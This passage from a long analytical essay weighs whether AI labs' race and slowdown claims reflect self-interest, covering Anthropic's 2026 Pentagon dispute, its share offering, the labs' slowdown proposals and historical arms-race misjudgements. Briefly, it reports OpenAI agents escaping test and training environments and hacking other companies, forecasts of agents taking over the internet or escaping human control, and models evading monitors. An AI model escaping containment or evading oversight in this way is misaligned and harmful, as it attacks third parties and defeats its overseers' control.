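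Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out, but the case provides some evidence against it. Amodei had several respectable reasons to give in. The department promised to obey the law, other companies would supply AI if Anthropic did not, and a cautious supplier might do more good inside the Pentagon than outside. Someone whose financial interests shaped his beliefs would probably have found one of these convincing. The year before, however, Amodei had set aside his scruples about taking money from Gulf governments. That money was worth far more to Anthropic than the Pentagon agreement, so he may have followed his conscience in 2026 because doing so cost Anthropic less.

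The dispute tested Anthropic's commitment to its limits rather than its belief in a race. Amodei and Michael were arguing about surveillance and weapons. Someone who believed that nothing mattered more than beating China might well have given the military whatever it wanted, but Amodei's argument about the race has always been more qualified. His refusal on surveillance followed from his January essay, which had ruled out mass surveillance at home. He wrote that essay during the negotiations, so it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's commitment than the contracts, which had contained the same limits for two years.

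The lawsuit also made public months of private emails, which might have revealed any hidden doubts. In the emails Lin describes, Amodei gave Michael much the same reasons for his limits that he gave everyone else. This is good evidence that he was sincere about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it is little evidence of whether he was sincere about China.

### Reputation, staff and military work

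A more cynical explanation is that refusing was good business. Anthropic sells itself as the careful lab, and giving up its best-known limits under pressure might have driven away customers and staff. It told the court that abandoning those limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If employees joined for that purpose, many might have left, and the labs compete hard for researchers. Elmore suspects something like this. Amodei had accused Sam Altman of supporting Anthropic in the dispute only to satisfy OpenAI's employees, and Elmore replies that Amodei is the one who has to worry about how he looks to his staff.

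This explanation is plausible for staff, and the brief from OpenAI and Google employees shows that Anthropic's position had admirers at its competitors. The evidence about customers supports it less, since the business customers in the court record were frightened by their connection with Anthropic rather than attracted by its principles. Others may have come to Claude because of the dispute, but revenue growth alone cannot show how many, since Anthropic also released much better models that year. A concern for staff would also bring the explanation back to selection. If Anthropic hired people because they cared about these limits, and then could not abandon the limits without losing those employees, its position would reflect its employees' real beliefs.

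Halt advocates can also point out that Anthropic refused little. It would let the military use Claude for cyberattacks and intelligence, and had agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions. When Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, Amodei assured the department that the company did not object. After Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic said that it had "supported American warfighters since June 2024" and intended to continue. It later offered to help national security agencies secure critical software free of charge.

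Much of the halt advocates' case is consistent with these facts. Anthropic wanted to be a major military supplier and was willing to quarrel with its customer over two uses out of many. Neither limit would have slowed the development of more capable AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence will escape human control has no reason to be reassured by a company that builds it quickly but refuses to let it be used for surveillance.

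### Elmore's reading

Elmore charges that the dispute foreshadows a time when Anthropic will be able to defy an elected government. This charge is about power, so the money Anthropic risked does not weaken it. Hegseth similarly wrote that the company's real aim was "to seize veto power" over military operations.

The best evidence for this charge is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders stated that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A general would have good reason to object to calling a company for permission during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other part in military decisions. The call would have been a way to relax the limits in an emergency, but a private company would still have had the final say.

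Most of Anthropic's other behaviour looks like that of a supplier declining certain work. It could not switch Claude off, it offered to help the department replace it, and it went to court when the government punished it. Anthropic also had no veto over the military, because the department had other suppliers and could replace it within months. The department said in June that it would no longer depend on a single AI provider, and by then it had already moved most of its AI work elsewhere.

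That could change if one lab pulled far ahead of the others. The government would then have no equivalent product to buy, and a refusal that was an inconvenience in 2026 could determine what the military could do. Elmore's fear would be reasonable in that case, though the dispute provides little evidence that Amodei is planning for such a future. A government with unrestricted use of the same AI would also be dangerous, and the two limits Anthropic defended were meant to guard against that.

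## Calls for a slowdown and Anthropic's share offering, 2026

While Anthropic was fighting the government in court, its leaders and OpenAI's began to say that AI development might have to slow down. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Some critics had already attributed the labs' warnings about China to financial motives, and others now said the same about the talk of slowing down.

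### What the labs promised

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent regulators a draft of the registration statement required to sell shares to the public. Three days later, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark warned that AI might soon be able to design and train its own successors. Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's new code.

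Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause", which many news outlets reported as a call by Anthropic for a pause. They expected Anthropic to use this option if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it. Nobody can yet provide such proof, and Favaro and Clark admitted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The only immediate steps Anthropic promised were to work on verification and organise discussions.

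OpenAI followed on 8 June with *Built for broad benefit*, by Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They did not say what would make a slowdown necessary, and the first of the three company goals they listed was to build an automated AI researcher.

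On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

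Pachocki (2026) went further on 6 September in *An Alien Mind*, writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, and that no lab could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer. He also promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but left OpenAI to decide when that was needed. In the same essay, he wrote that OpenAI was steering its research towards self-improving AI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

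About a week later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, declared that "we must slow the pace". AI had been improving much faster since the summer, he wrote, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack could be capable of taking over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
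2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders see what the company is doing but does not slow it down. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean "halting model training or technical progress", and that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. He therefore had not abandoned the entente strategy. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily.

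In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that left humanity without control of its future. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and noted that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

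Their suggested measure was perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that this would miss much of what makes models capable. Labs first train a model to predict text, then use rewards to teach it to solve problems, and perplexity measures only the first stage. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan showed that a limit on perplexity would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its o3 model, although o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's measure of general ability, against 137 for GPT-4.5. He added that labs could easily make their perplexity look worse without weakening their models, and that a limit might push them towards reward-based training, which he considers riskier. He suggested also tracking models' overall ability, their skill at evading monitors and how much they speed up AI research.

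Kaplan's first objection has some independent support. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best ones do. If the same is true of the leading labs' models, even a complete freeze on perplexity might only halve the pace of progress. Kaplan's reply did not commit Anthropic to any particular limit.

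It is hard to say whether either company chose its position on perplexity out of self-interest. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that each lab measures its models on its own data, so their published figures do not show which of them a shared limit would stop first.

### The money and the votes

Anthropic's valuation in May was $965 billion, higher than OpenAI's. Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) put it at about $1.2 trillion in late November, slightly below OpenAI's. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $81 billion a year, against roughly $70 billion for OpenAI.

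Anthropic's public filing of 26 October gave more detail about its finances. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, which may be part of the same total. At October's rate, $800 billion is almost ten years of revenue, so Anthropic needs to keep growing quickly.

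A public listing would make it much easier for founders, employees and earlier investors to sell their shares. At the May valuation, a 1 per cent stake was worth $9.65 billion. The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to Fortune's October article on the company's share structure, so a founder with a 1 per cent stake would keep about $1.93 billion. The pledge makes personal greed a less convincing explanation for what the founders say, but someone who plans to give shares away still has a reason to want them to be valuable. The pledge also does not bind other investors, such as Aschenbrenner's fund.

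The founders can give away their shares without giving up control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one special share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the board, but by Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees together can overrule it. Fortune reports that the founders keep this power until the number of them in their holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. The 80 per cent pledge therefore does not answer Elmore's charge that Anthropic's leaders want power rather than money.

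Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing also lists the Pentagon as a risk to the business, following their dispute that year. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that Anthropic devoted 69,800 words to risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

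Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He found only brief mentions of existential risk, and a plan to slow down only if the whole industry did. He describes "closing the loop", Anthropic's term for having AI improve itself, as the core of the company's business plan. Anthropic told investors it would lose to competitors if it failed to do this. In June, Favaro and Clark had presented the same development as a possible reason to pause.

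### Cover for the offering, or no call at all

The June post appeared three days after the confidential filing, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports that some observers suspected Anthropic of trying to raise interest in its shares. Nolan also recalls an earlier charge by David Sacks that the company had a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wanted rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. Nolan notes that in February Anthropic had dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It had replaced this unilateral promise with an expectation that depended on everyone else.

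Futurism argued that a pause in June would "cement Anthropic's dominance", because its models were generally considered the best. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the post a "bait and switch" that warned of runaway AI but presented evidence only of faster coding under human control.

The post contained plenty to impress investors. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2024, and in a test of speeding up a small AI model's training, Claude had gone from a threefold speedup to a 52-fold one in under a year. But anyone warning that AI might soon improve itself would need to present such figures. Favaro and Clark also weakened their own case with caveats that writers who only wanted to sell shares would probably have left out. They called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and reported that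 when researchers had already chosen a good next step, Claude's suggestions beat theirs only about 20 per cent of the time.

ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, made nearly the opposite complaint in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. It argued that both June posts were deliberately vague, so that people worried about AI would think Anthropic favored caution while investors would think it planned to move fast. It pointed out that when CNN asked Clark whether Anthropic wanted the industry to slow down or pause, he replied, "We're going to keep building it." Two years earlier, Amodei had called pausing the most extreme version of an extreme position.

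ControlAI is right that neither company called for an immediate pause. But it leaves out Favaro and Clark's statement that they expect Anthropic to slow down if others verifiably do, which goes further than a general remark about having options. ControlAI's charge that the companies speak differently to different audiences gained some support in October, when Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a business necessity. But the June post had already described that work to the public in detail.

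Other critics focused less on motives. The Internet Governance Project (IGP) argued that countries would never trust each other enough to stop, and that Anthropic's warnings encouraged Washington to see AI as a weapon in its competition with China. If so, a call to slow down could strengthen the idea of a national race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected to letting the head of the company winning the commercial race help set its speed.

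### Why no lab would stop alone

Favaro and Clark wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because it would only change which lab led. When Anthropic dropped its safety promise in February, Kaplan had said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". The July petition blamed "intense competitive pressure", and in November Altman and Brockman said that shared rules were needed to keep careful labs from falling behind.

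These statements are mostly about competition between companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the argument about countries in September, when he said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If DeepSeek is as far behind as its founder said, a rival in San Francisco gives Anthropic a stronger reason not to stop than DeepSeek does. Amodei also warned that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

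The argument is convincing for a long pause but less so for a short one, as OpenAI's experience shows. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and in August *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) described the company as slowing its frontier work over safety concerns. OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Yet in late November Parekh gave the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same score. OpenAI might have been ahead without the interruptions, but it remained competitive despite them.

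### Statements and acts that self-interest would not predict

Critics say that when a lab warns about China, it wants contracts and looser rules, and that when it calls for a slowdown, it wants publicity or wants to freeze its lead. Because self-interest could explain either position, a lab's statements can't show whether self-interest is the motive. The two explanations for the slowdown calls also conflict, since investors who valued Anthropic at about a trillion dollars were counting on growth that a real freeze would prevent.

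Futurism's version implies that the leading company should want a pause more than its competitors do. In June that company was Anthropic. But OpenAI published similar language four days later, and in July the chief scientist of Meta, which was further behind, signed the petition. This is some evidence against the idea that slowdown talk was mainly a way to protect a lead, but it is not decisive. A company that is behind might hope to catch up during a slowdown, and people who sign petitions do not necessarily speak for their employers.

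A purely self-interested lab would be most likely to support mild limits that also applied to its competitors, and most of the 2026 proposals fit that description. But a lab that sincerely feared losing control of AI would also want limits for everyone, since it would gain little safety by stopping while others continued. Statements and acts that go against a lab's own interests are therefore better evidence of its motives.

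| Statement or act | Why it would count against self-interest | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down while competitors continue | The lab risks losing customers and its lead | Yes at OpenAI, for limited periods. Anthropic has not promised to do so |
| Publishing closely guarded technical figures | Competitors learn how far the lab has got | Yes, at both companies |
| Telling investors that safety will come before growth | The shares may fetch less | Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing played down its willingness to pay for safety |
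| Criticising one's employer before a share offering | It could harm the employer and the critic's career | Yes, from two researchers at Anthropic |
| Supporting rules that bind the lab itself | The lab loses freedom and may face penalties | Mixed. Anthropic has backed some state laws, but OpenAI has opposed mandatory audits |

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence here that a lab will sometimes give up speed for safety. OpenAI said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but its agents had hacked into other companies, and carrying on could have led to lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. Pausing after an accident is also easier to explain by self-interest than pausing before one.

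OpenAI gave up less by publishing its perplexity figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic published its own figures within two weeks, although it was arguing against using such figures as the limit.

The filing is evidence against the charge that Anthropic talks about catastrophe to excite investors. It was an obvious place to emphasise the subject, but Mowshowitz found less about it there than in the company's other writing. However, Anthropic did not tell investors that it might slow down at their expense, which makes its calls for restraint less convincing.

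Amodei's change of mind also went against his financial interest in one respect. He opposed a pause in 2024 but called for slower progress in September 2026, when Anthropic was worth far more and was about to sell shares. Motivated reasoning would more likely have made him less willing to slow down as the financial stakes grew. He explained that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is plausible, but the slowdown he asked for would preserve Anthropic's commercial advantage, so the company would not have to give up much.

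Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, made a clearer sacrifice by resigning in September, seven weeks before the public filing. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Neither statement was likely to help sell shares. The statements are good evidence that some people inside the company are sincerely afraid, but not that its leaders would put that fear before growth.

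Lobbying may be a better guide to what a company's leaders want. In the week of Pachocki's essay, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Pachocki had just written that outside auditors could enforce safety requirements. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. A company can support audits in general and still have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but backing a bill that carried penalties would have exposed OpenAI to more risk than publishing the essay did.

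## Race claims from people with little money at stake

Altman, Amodei and Aschenbrenner could all expect to profit if governments accepted that America must beat China in AI. But people with little or nothing to gain have made similar claims, so money may not explain theirs, or any mistakes in them. In the 1940s and again in the 1950s, some of the ablest scientists and analysts in the United States became sincerely convinced that a totalitarian enemy was racing them to a decisive weapon, though for most of each episode it was not.

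Haydn Belfield (2022), who studied existential risk at Cambridge, compared the two episodes in *Are you really in a race?*, an essay for people who worry about AI. He drew mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner and later a whistleblower.

### Szilard and the German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. By 1939 scientists in Germany had split the uranium atom, and Szilard, who had lived in Berlin when Hitler came to power, feared what the Nazis would do with the discovery. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt that warned of German research on nuclear weapons and urged an American effort to match it. He asked Albert Einstein to sign it because Roosevelt had heard of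 Einstein.

Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. In June 1942, Germany's leaders considered a crash programme of their own and decided against it. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists advising him thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Arms factories needed the workers and raw materials. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, also could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project achieved its first chain reaction in December 1942, so most of its work and spending came after Germany had dropped out. In its most expensive year it cost 0.4 per cent of the American economy.

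Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, heard only in the autumn of 1944, from a British colleague, that there was no German bomb programme to deter. He resigned, and by Ellsberg's account he was the only scientist on the project to do so. Officials threatened to deport him if he told colleagues why. A reader of Belfield's essay pointed out that the others at Los Alamos could have learned what Rotblat knew. Most had joined to beat Germany, yet they stayed when it was reasonably clear that Germany was not competing.

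Szilard cannot plausibly be accused of using Germany as a pretext, because once Germany was beaten he turned against using the weapon he had campaigned for. In July 1945 he organised a petition, with 70 signatures, asking the United States to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. Physics Today (1987) recounts that he had already pleaded with Washington for international control of atomic materials, and that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, once wanted to imprison him as a security risk. If Szilard had wanted only money or influence from the project, he would have had no reason to fall out with the people running it.

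It is harder to say whether Szilard was wrong to warn in 1939 that Germany might build a bomb, because it could have. One critic accused Belfield of hindsight, arguing that even a modest chance of a Nazi monopoly justified the project. Belfield largely agrees, and calls the scientists "arguably right" to act on what they knew at the time. The clearer mistakes came later, in taking two years to find out that Germany had given up and then changing almost nothing in response.

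### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the Sputnik satellite. In November the Gaither Report, by a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind in missiles. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, with thousands to follow. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate.

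Satellite photographs helped to end the scare in 1961. Ellsberg recalled that the new intelligence showed four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, against about 40 American ones. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, but even the higher figure is a small fraction of the several hundred that analysts had predicted. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

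Forecasts of a missile gap benefited the Air Force, which operated the bombers and ICBMs that a gap would justify, and the companies that built them. John F. Kennedy also used the gap to attack the Republicans, though Belfield thinks it is still unclear how much he believed in it. Army and Navy analysts disagreed with the high estimates and turned out to be closer to the truth, but officials sidelined them. Their services also had an interest in doubting the gap, because they were competing with the Air Force for money. The services' interests help explain who made which forecast, but an outsider could not have used them to decide which one to believe.

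Ellsberg had much less to gain. He joined RAND, which then worked mainly for the Air Force, straight from graduate study. His starting salary was as high as any his father had ever earned, and his former adviser at Harvard accused him of selling out. Ellsberg answered that after what he had learned at RAND, he would gladly work there without pay. One piece of evidence that he meant it is that he and a colleague, both in their twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to use it.

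Ellsberg believed in the missile gap partly because of his colleagues. He admired them for arguing bluntly, working at all hours and believing that they were saving the world. They also thought that they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or even the president. Secrecy made this worse, because the estimates of Soviet missiles were classified and he could not test them against outside opinions. Reading them also made him feel that he knew what was really going on. "My clearances had been my undoing," he wrote. The 1961 estimate that disproved the gap had an even higher classification, so the public continued to believe in it. The United States did not slow its missile programme when the truth came out.

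Szilard and Ellsberg are good evidence that people can mistakenly believe in a race without a financial motive. Szilard's judgement could have been distorted by his personal experience of the Nazis, and Ellsberg's by his loyalty to an institution whose members shared one secret picture of the enemy.

### Groups that exaggerate threats

In "Myths of Empire" (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder proposed a theory of how such exaggerations take hold. An aggressive foreign policy gives large benefits to a few groups, such as armed services and arms manufacturers, while everyone else shares the burden. Those groups therefore have more reason to organise than the rest of the public. They also know more about the supposed threat, so they are hard to contradict. Each group may want only one programme, but they trade support, and the country ends up with a more aggressive policy than any of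 them would have chosen. Leaders may also come to believe the stories they told to win support, which experiments on self-persuasion make more plausible.

Rendall and colleagues apply Snyder's work to AI. They compare the technology industry's lobbying about a race with past cases in which groups that had privileged information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

The theory fits the missile gap well, since the Air Force had both a large stake and secret intelligence, but it fits Szilard poorly. He was a refugee with no organisation behind him, and he had to use Einstein's name to get the president's attention.

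The frontier labs fall between these cases. They have a concentrated interest, and they know more than outsiders about how capable AI is becoming. But they have no comparable advantage in knowing what China intends. They can see Chinese attempts to copy their models, and their security staff may hear more from the government, but any specialist who reads Chinese can find most of the evidence about Beijing's plans and chip supplies. Exaggerated claims about China should therefore be easier to correct than those about Soviet missiles were in 1958.

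Two famous mistakes do not show that fears of a race are usually mistaken. Belfield mentions several other cases, including one in which American officials underestimated their rival.

| Case | What officials or scientists feared or expected | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1939–44 | Germany might build one first | Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942 |
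| Soviet bombers, 1954–57 | Hundreds of long-range bombers | The Soviet Union had about 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, and they could not reach the mainland United States |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1957–61 | Several hundred by 1960 or 1961 | Four, by Ellsberg's account |
| American biological weapons, 1970s | Soviet officials assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning them | The United States had ended its programme |
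| Soviet atomic bomb, 1940s | American officials thought it would take a decade | The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years after the first American test |

One reader objected that Belfield had picked cases that supported his lessons. Belfield conceded that his essay could not show whether overestimating or underestimating rivals was more common, and said he had meant it as a cautionary tale. There is some reason to expect overestimates, because officials fear being caught unprepared and armed services need a threat to justify their budgets. But underestimating a rival's speed can also be a bad mistake, as it was with the Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union built it quickly partly by spying on the Manhattan Project, much as Aschenbrenner expects China to do with AI.

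In 2022 Belfield warned that well-meaning people working on AI safety might one day persuade themselves that there was an "AGI gap" with China and campaign for an American crash programme. Aschenbrenner published his essay two years later. Belfield saw many similarities between RAND in the 1950s and AI risk circles, including blunt argument, odd hours, high starting salaries for some, and an urgency few outsiders shared. He had even heard people say they were not bothering with pensions. If he is right, the personal sacrifices common in the field are very little evidence that people's claims are accurate, though they are good evidence that people believe them.

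### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing shares he had already earned when he refused, like Aschenbrenner, to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress, and resigned in April 2024, the month the company fired Aschenbrenner. He told his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly".

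Daniel Kokotajlo valued his shares at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the figure at about $2 million. When the forum user simeon_c suggested that donors should reward him, Kokotajlo replied that the shares had probably been about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. With his own valuation, this implies that the family had about $2 million and that he was prepared to keep only $300,000 of it.

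Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said that it had never taken back such shares and never would. It also released most former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo's decision still counts as a costly signal, because he expected to lose the money when he made it.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the agreement was a signal about OpenAI, not about China. He wrote on the forum that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he wanted to say. Refusing may also have helped his career. Another commenter thought that he had a decent chance of leading work on AI safety, and that anyone who had signed such an agreement probably should not. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose scenario "AI 2027" reached millions of readers, including Vice President Vance.

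Like the secrecy at RAND, the agreements kept people quiet. The same participant had met many people who were so unsure what they had promised OpenAI that they said almost nothing about it. Most of the people with the experience to correct a mistaken picture of the company therefore had a reason to stay silent, whatever they were paid.

Kokotajlo still expects a race with China. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, he predicted that if nobody intervenes, AI companies will automate their own research as fast as they can and work with the government to put AI in charge of weapons and factories, because Americans will fear that China is doing the same. He thinks even a more careful government would slow down by only a few months, since a longer delay would let China win. Under these conditions, he thinks AI is more likely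 than not to escape human control.

Kokotajlo predicts a race, but he does not want the United States to try to win it. In July 2026 his organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a deal between all major world powers "to avoid a dangerous race". Under the deal, labs would publish how they train their models, so the United States would give up its lead in methods but keep its lead in computing power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of anything like this at 5 to 20 per cent, and he thinks it would still carry roughly a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

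Kokotajlo also thinks the United States could begin to slow down alone and then invite China to match it. In his view, much of China's progress depends on copying American advances, so slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too. This argument counters the claim that any American delay would let China win. It would be less convincing if Chinese labs caught up and no longer had much to copy.

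Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both turned down OpenAI's agreement, and both thought in 2024 that AGI might well arrive by 2027. Yet Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win and then negotiate, while Kokotajlo wants it to negotiate first. Their estimates of the danger may explain most of the difference. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5 per cent in 2023, and Kokotajlo told the New York Times in 2024 that the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity was 70 per cent. A 5 per cent risk can seem smaller than the danger of losing to China, but a 70 per cent risk makes winning hardly worthwhile.

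Aschenbrenner gave the 5 per cent estimate before he had his fund, which weakens the fund as an alternative explanation for it. Kokotajlo has an incentive to make alarming forecasts, because his reputation rests on them and his organisation depends on people taking them seriously. But in late 2025 he moved his median date for AGI later, into the 2030s, which made his best-known scenario look less accurate. If he has kept his OpenAI shares, the slowdown he recommends would also probably reduce their value.

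### "Superintelligence Strategy"

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, advised the United States against a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit best known for a statement that AI could cause human extinction. Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Wang, who ran Scale AI at the time, had much more obvious interests, which would lead one to expect them to call for a race.

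*Superintelligence Strategy* opposed a government programme to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project because it could lead to conflict between the superpowers (Fortune, 2025). A rival that saw the United States pulling ahead might try to sabotage the programme or start a war. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, added on a Lawfare podcast that nobody could assume one country would have a substantial lead. The paper also warned that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

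The three proposed deterrence instead of a race. Under what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power would deter the others from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to disable their projects, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with attacks on data centres. They also wanted governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and to secure domestic supplies of AI chips and drones in case a crisis over Taiwan cut off imports.

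Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work as planned. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over research that looked harmless. Kokotajlo proposes getting a similar result by agreement. Each side would build its new data centres in third countries, or fit them with switches that the other side controls, so that either side could destroy the other's new centres without starting a war.

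The authors' interests pointed in several directions:

- **Wang** ran a company with a large defence agreement. Transformer reports that the day after Trump's inauguration, about six weeks before the paper appeared, he took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".
- **Schmidt** had led the national commission that pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI. He had also started a military drone company, which could benefit from the paper's advice on drones.
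- **Hendrycks** advised both Scale AI and Elon Musk's xAI, but for a token salary of one dollar from each. His ties to the industry were therefore closer than his pay suggests.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* introduced Schmidt and Wang by their best-known jobs. The job titles showed that both came from the technology industry, but did not disclose interests such as a defence contract or a drone company.

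The advice on chips, drones and military competition is what one would expect from authors with defence interests. The case against a Manhattan Project is harder to explain this way. Such a project would have needed enormous amounts of training data, which Scale sold, but it might have taken business from the private labs among Scale's customers, so Wang's interest was not entirely clear. The paper may also be a compromise of the kind Snyder describes, in which each author supported the others' favourite proposals. Hendrycks would then have gained two influential allies for deterrence, while Schmidt and Wang would have gained a safety researcher's support for a stronger defence industry. Such a trade would have made the policy more cautious about superintelligence than Wang's advertisement had been.

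Like the authors with contracts, the Center for AI Safety's sister organisation, which lobbies for AI safety, used the language of national leadership. It urged policymakers to adopt the strategy partly "to ensure U.S. leadership". The organisation had no AI models to sell, but it needed to persuade policymakers in Washington.

In June 2025, three months after warning against a government race to superintelligence, Wang joined Meta to lead its new superintelligence lab. The move does not contradict the paper, which opposed a bid for national dominance but did not ask companies to stop building AI. But it gave Wang a direct stake in how fast Meta could build AI.

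## How far a speaker's interest should count against a sincere claim

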